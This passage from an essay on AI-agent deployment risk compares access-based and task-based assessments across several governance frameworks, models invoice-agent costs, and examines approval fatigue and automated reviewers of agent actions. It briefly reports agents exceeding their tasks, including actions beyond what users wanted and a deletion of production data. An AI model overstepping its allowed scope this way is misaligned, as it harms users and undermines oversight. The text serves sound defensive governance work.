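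Removing the permissions listed in the settings leaves in place any access the deployer doesn't know about. Testing the restrictions can reveal some of this access, but only by the routes someone thinks to try. Before each run, Davidovich and colleagues tried to do what the policy forbade, and they stopped the run if any restriction failed. A deployer could likewise try the agent's token on an empty test volume, which would have shown Crane what his token could delete.

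## Deciding on a deployment with both factors

A deployer who knows what an agent can access still has to decide whether to let it start work. The access view and the task view lead to different checks, and a deployer who uses only one set will approve some deployments that should have been stopped.

### Following one view alone

Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment* is almost entirely an access checklist. Its seven questions cover the agent's credentials, its logs, human oversight, the model's resistance to attack, the guardrails in its tools, input and output screening, and testing. No question concerns the agent's job, so an agent that translates memos and one that pays suppliers can get identical results. Google offers the checklist only as a way to start a discussion.

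Microsoft takes the same view but gives more practical advice. Deployers should use separate roles for reading and writing, require extra approval before an agent deletes or exports anything, and practise shutting the agent off. These precautions would probably have prevented the PocketOS deletion. But a company that took all of them could still lose money whenever its agent paid the wrong supplier within its limits, because none of them involves asking whether an agent should pay suppliers.

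A company that followed only the task view would start with that question and keep hazardous jobs for people. It would have approved the PocketOS repair, since work in a test environment is routine. It might also refuse jobs that could be acceptable with narrow access.

IMDA describes an agent that handles payroll, a seemingly dangerous task to delegate, at Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a credential that sets which employee records the agent can use, the limits on expense claims and the maximum total transfer. Salaries and bank details stay inside secure hardware, and the agent sees only reference codes. The hardware also blocks any action the credential doesn't allow. The agent could still approve a false expense claim below the limit, and the case study gives no error rates. But if the hardware works as described,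 the agent can't empty the company's account or leak anyone's salary.

### Singapore's framework

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI combines both factors. The country's digital ministry announced the first version in January 2026 (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). IMDA published version 1.5 in May, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it in June.

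IMDA distinguishes an agent's *action-space*, the range of actions its tools and permissions allow, from its *autonomy*, how freely it can decide how to reach a goal. A coding agent that can browse the web and change files, but needs approval at each step, has a large action-space and little autonomy. An agent that can freely search and read files to diagnose a fault, but can't change any, has a smaller action-space and more autonomy.

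Neither concept covers the task itself, so IMDA accounts for it in a risk assessment. An organisation first weighs the risk against the benefits to decide whether the task suits an agent. Ordinary software with fixed rules may do some tasks better. The organisation then limits the agent's tools, permissions and autonomy, and finally decides whether it can accept the remaining risk.

IMDA lists nine factors for the first of these decisions. It sorts them by whether they affect the likelihood of harm or its impact, but they also divide between task and access:

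| Factor | Affects | Task, access or both |
|---|---|---|
| Domain and use | Impact | Task |
| Task complexity | Likelihood | Task |
| Access to sensitive data | Impact | Both: the task needs some data, and the deployer may grant more |
| Access to external systems | Impact and likelihood | Both, for the same reason |
| Scope of actions | Impact | Both, for the same reason |
| Reversibility | Impact | Both: it depends on the action and on backups or delays |
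| Autonomy | Likelihood | Both: an open-ended task leaves more to the agent, and approval steps leave it less |
| System complexity | Likelihood | Both: a hard task may call for several agents, but the deployer chooses the design |
| Outside provider | Likelihood | Access: the deployer has less control over the agent's limits |

IMDA's order is a little awkward. Most of its factors involve access, so an organisation has to assess the agent's access when it chooses the job, but it limits that access only afterwards. If it assesses the broad access that a vendor offers by default, it may reject a job that would be acceptable with less. It would do better to assess the job twice, once with only the access the job needs and once with the access the agent will have. The difference between the two results is the risk added by the excess access. IMDA allows for this by telling organisations to repeat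 the process as they learn more. But it doesn't weight the factors, so two companies could reach opposite decisions on the same deployment.

One of IMDA's case studies shows how a company might turn such factors into decisions. Dayos, which sells software for automating office work, scored each type of internal IT request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles 60% of requests, including password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent diagnoses the fault and an engineer approves the repair. Dayos does not use the agent for the remaining 10%, which include production deployments and security changes.

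This scheme is sensible, but one of its classifications looks doubtful. Dayos lets the agent handle access requests because it considers them fully reversible. An administrator can revoke an impostor's access, but the impostor will still know whatever they have already read. Only the user who made the request confirms the agent's proposal, so that step wouldn't stop an impostor.

Tan (2026), in *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*, reported on 7 October that Singapore's government was considering how to adapt its frameworks to more autonomous agents. A week later, IMDA announced a starter kit for testing agents, according to Chee (2026) in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*.

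### Grading by autonomy and reach

AWS's *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* sorts deployments into four scopes by what the agent can change and how closely people oversee it, not by the agent's task. It illustrates all four with a calendar agent. In Scope 1, the agent finds a free time and a person books the meeting. In Scope 2, it sends the invitation after getting approval. In Scope 3, it books the meeting without asking for approval. In Scope 4, it learns from a summary of one meeting that six people agreed to hold another, and books it without anyone requesting it. AWS recommends stronger controls at each higher scope.

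AWS's *A governance framework for building trustworthy agentic AI*, a guide for public bodies, places an agent in Scope 3 or higher if it can change anything without a person approving that specific change. A deployer can usually check this from the agent's settings, without predicting its behaviour, so the matrix is easier to apply than IMDA's list.

The calendar example supports the access view, because one task gets four different grades. But the matrix doesn't distinguish well between tasks. An agent that books meetings and one that pays invoices both belong in Scope 3 if neither asks for approval before acting, although someone can move a wrongly booked meeting in a minute.

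AWS also regards the risk from read-only agents as limited because they can't act directly. That underrates the risk of leaks, since an agent that reads private records and fetches web pages can disclose data without changing anything. The matrix helps a company choose controls once it has decided to give a job to an agent, but it offers little help with that decision.

### Four deployments ranked three ways

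Suppose a company is considering four agents. The first summarises a mailbox but also has permission to send mail. The second repairs a test system with a company-wide token. The third pays invoices, one per run, with a card capped at 10,000 dollars a payment. The fourth answers questions from public data and can't change anything. These are invented losses in dollars per run:

| Deployment | Expected loss within needed access | Expected loss from excess access | Total expected loss | Worst possible loss |
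|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | 0.20 | 20 | 20.20 | 100,000 |
| Test repair | 2 | 500 | 502 | 500,000 |
| Invoices | 20 | 10 | 30 | 10,000 |
| Public data | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 100 |

The repair figures come from the earlier example of the two credentials. The mailbox agent leaks private mail worth 100,000 dollars once in 5,000 runs. The invoice agent overpays an approved supplier by 4,000 dollars once in 200 runs. The invoice agent's card works with any merchant, which the job doesn't require, and once in 1,000 runs the agent pays 10,000 dollars to a fake supplier.

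Ranking deployments by task hazard alone uses the expected loss within the access the task needs. Ranking them by access alone uses the worst possible loss, and ranking them by both uses the total expected loss.

| Rank | Task hazard alone | Access alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Invoices | Test repair | Test repair |
| 2 | Test repair | Mailbox | Invoices |
| 3 | Mailbox | Invoices | Mailbox |
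| 4 | Public data | Public data | Public data |

When a company counts both task hazard and access, the repair agent ranks as the highest risk, and the right decision is to replace its company-wide token before the agent starts. That reduces the agent's expected loss from $502 to $2 a run. A company that looked only at task hazard would concentrate on the invoice agent and let the repair agent start with the company-wide token.

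Ranking by access alone puts the mailbox agent above the invoice agent, because a leaked mailbox costs ten times as much as the largest payment. The company might then consider the cap on the card sufficient and leave the payments unchecked. Including the task reverses the order, because the invoice agent makes costly mistakes more often, and most of its expected loss comes from payments it has permission to make. The company therefore needs a way to catch wrong payments as well as a cap. The public-data agent ranks last either way, and the company can deploy it as it is.

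AWS's test would put the first three agents in Scope 3 or higher, so the company could not use it to decide which to deal with first.

The order of the mailbox and invoice agents could easily change. If leaks happened once in 2,500 runs instead of once in 5,000, the mailbox agent would rank higher. The repair agent is more likely to keep its rank, because it would stay first as long as it deleted production data at least about once in 18,000 runs. Yearly losses also depend on how often each agent runs. If the company ran the repair agent once a week and paid 20 invoices on each of 250 working days, it would lose about 26,000 dollars a year from the repair agent and 150,000 from the invoice agent.

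The mailbox agent doesn't need permission to send mail, so the company should remove that permission whichever agent ranks higher on these estimates. Once the company has removed all the excess access, ranking by both factors gives the same order as ranking by task hazard alone. A quick look at the task beforehand can help the company avoid designing access for a hopeless job, but it can't fairly judge a promising job until it has removed the excess access.

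### From needed access to an approval step

The invoice agent's risk comes partly from excess access and partly from the job, so it is a good case for working through the choices in order. The company first defines the access the agent needs, which is to read invoices and purchase orders and to pay approved suppliers up to the cap. Someone in accounts has to help, because the security team probably doesn't know which suppliers are genuine. The company also has to update the list of approved suppliers whenever it takes on a new one.

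The company then removes the excess by restricting the card to suppliers on the list, which reduces the expected loss from 30 dollars an invoice to 20. The drawback is that a new supplier's invoice has to wait until someone approves the supplier.

Coding agents involve a similar trade-off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability and any work that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. Davidovich and colleagues found that tight restrictions also made coding agents finish fewer tasks. But sandboxing lets an agent ask for permission less often. Develeap's *Claude Code Sandboxing* reports that it reduced permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal testing. Skipping those prompts is safe only if the deployer has configured the sandbox correctly, as *Reframing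 LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out.

Next, the company makes mistakes recoverable. It can't count on getting money back from a supplier, but it can hold each payment for a day while ordinary software looks for duplicates and unusual amounts. Like staging a file, this leaves time to cancel. Suppose the hold prevents half of the remaining losses, bringing the expected loss down to 10 dollars an invoice. The company would then pay its suppliers a day later and might miss some early-payment discounts.

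An approval step could reduce the loss further, but it takes up staff time. Let $c$ be the share of the expected loss that the reviewer prevents, $L$ the expected loss per reviewed action and $k$ the cost of a review. The approval step is worth its cost if

$$cL > k$$

If reviewing an invoice costs $3 of someone's time and the expected loss is $10, the reviewer has to prevent at least 30% of that loss to cover the cost of the review.

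### Approval fatigue

The best evidence on whether people can do this comes from coding agents, and it is discouraging. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that paid testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a decline called approval fatigue. At the testers' average rate, reviewing every invoice would cost $3 per invoice and save $1.36. Accountants who check their own employer's payments may well do better than testers working on somebody else's code.

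In ordinary use, Anthropic found that people approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that people were careless. But a quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts switched off. Zhong and colleagues found automatic approval in 80 of the 105 file-misuse reports where the user's review was part of the problem. In 31 of the 105, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do.

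Users' own accounts are consistent with this. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners and found that 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, while 20.6% approved them by default and 33.6% had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate how careful they are, so the true figures may be worse. In a much smaller study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts. This turns a single approval into a standing permission, so the approval step widens the agent's access.

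Setting rules in advance doesn't necessarily help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day. Some reviewed every action individually, while others first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the people who set them blocked about 40% of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with 60% for those who reviewed each action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved two-thirds of the out-of-task actions they were asked about. Some of these actions were harmless, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, and participants may have welcomed them. The study therefore measures how often agents were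 allowed to exceed their task, not how often they did harm.

Asking for review less often is more promising. Suppose the company sends only one invoice in ten to a person, choosing those with large amounts or new bank details, and these account for 7 of the remaining 10 dollars of expected loss per invoice, averaged over all invoices. Each reviewed invoice then carries an expected loss of 70 dollars, so a 3-dollar review is worthwhile even if the reviewer prevents only 5% of that loss. The reviewer is also likely to pay more attention when there are fewer requests.

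IMDA recommends this kind of selection, with approval steps for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions and short requests that make the risk clear. In one case study, Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy explains complex commands in plain language before asking the user to approve them. IMDA also suggests tracking how often reviewers reject requests and how quickly they respond. But a low rejection rate could mean that the agent rarely makes mistakes. Occasionally adding a fake bad invoice, as Anthropic did with commands, would better test whether reviewers read the requests.

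A deployer can also use a second model as the reviewer, since a model doesn't get tired. The automatic check in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. In an earlier test, it caught 83% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

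These are Anthropic's tests of its own product, but the gap between 89% and 13.6% is too large to dismiss. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Its figures suggest that this will work only if the reviews are rare enough for people to stay alert.

### When to decline the task

Finally, the company has to compare the agent with the alternative. Suppose a clerk costs 10 dollars an invoice, 8 in time and 2 in mistakes. With the original card and no other safeguards, the agent's mistakes alone cost 30 dollars an invoice, so the company should not use it.

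With the safeguards, the answer depends on how much loss the reviewer prevents. If the reviewer prevents half of the loss on the selected invoices, the agent's remaining mistakes cost 6.50 dollars an invoice. Reviews add an average of 0.30 dollars. If maintaining the supplier list and delaying payments add another dollar, the total is 7.80, which is less than the clerk costs. But if the reviewer prevents only 5% of the loss, the total rises to 10.95, and the company should keep the clerk. The company should therefore find out how well the approval step works before approving the deployment.

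The company could also give the agent only part of the task. The agent might pay invoices that exactly match a purchase order and leave the rest to the clerk. The company would save less, but the agent would avoid many of the decisions it is most likely to get wrong.

Declining a deployment also costs money, because the company keeps paying people for work an agent might do more cheaply. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* argues that this cost grows as agents become able to do the work of whole teams, and that it now weighs heavily in favour of using them. Anthropic sells agents, but its reasoning is sound when a company can absorb the possible losses, though much weaker when a single mistake could ruin the company. A decision to decline can also be temporary. Dayos plans to reconsider some of the requests it withholds from its agent once it has seen better safeguards work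 in practice.
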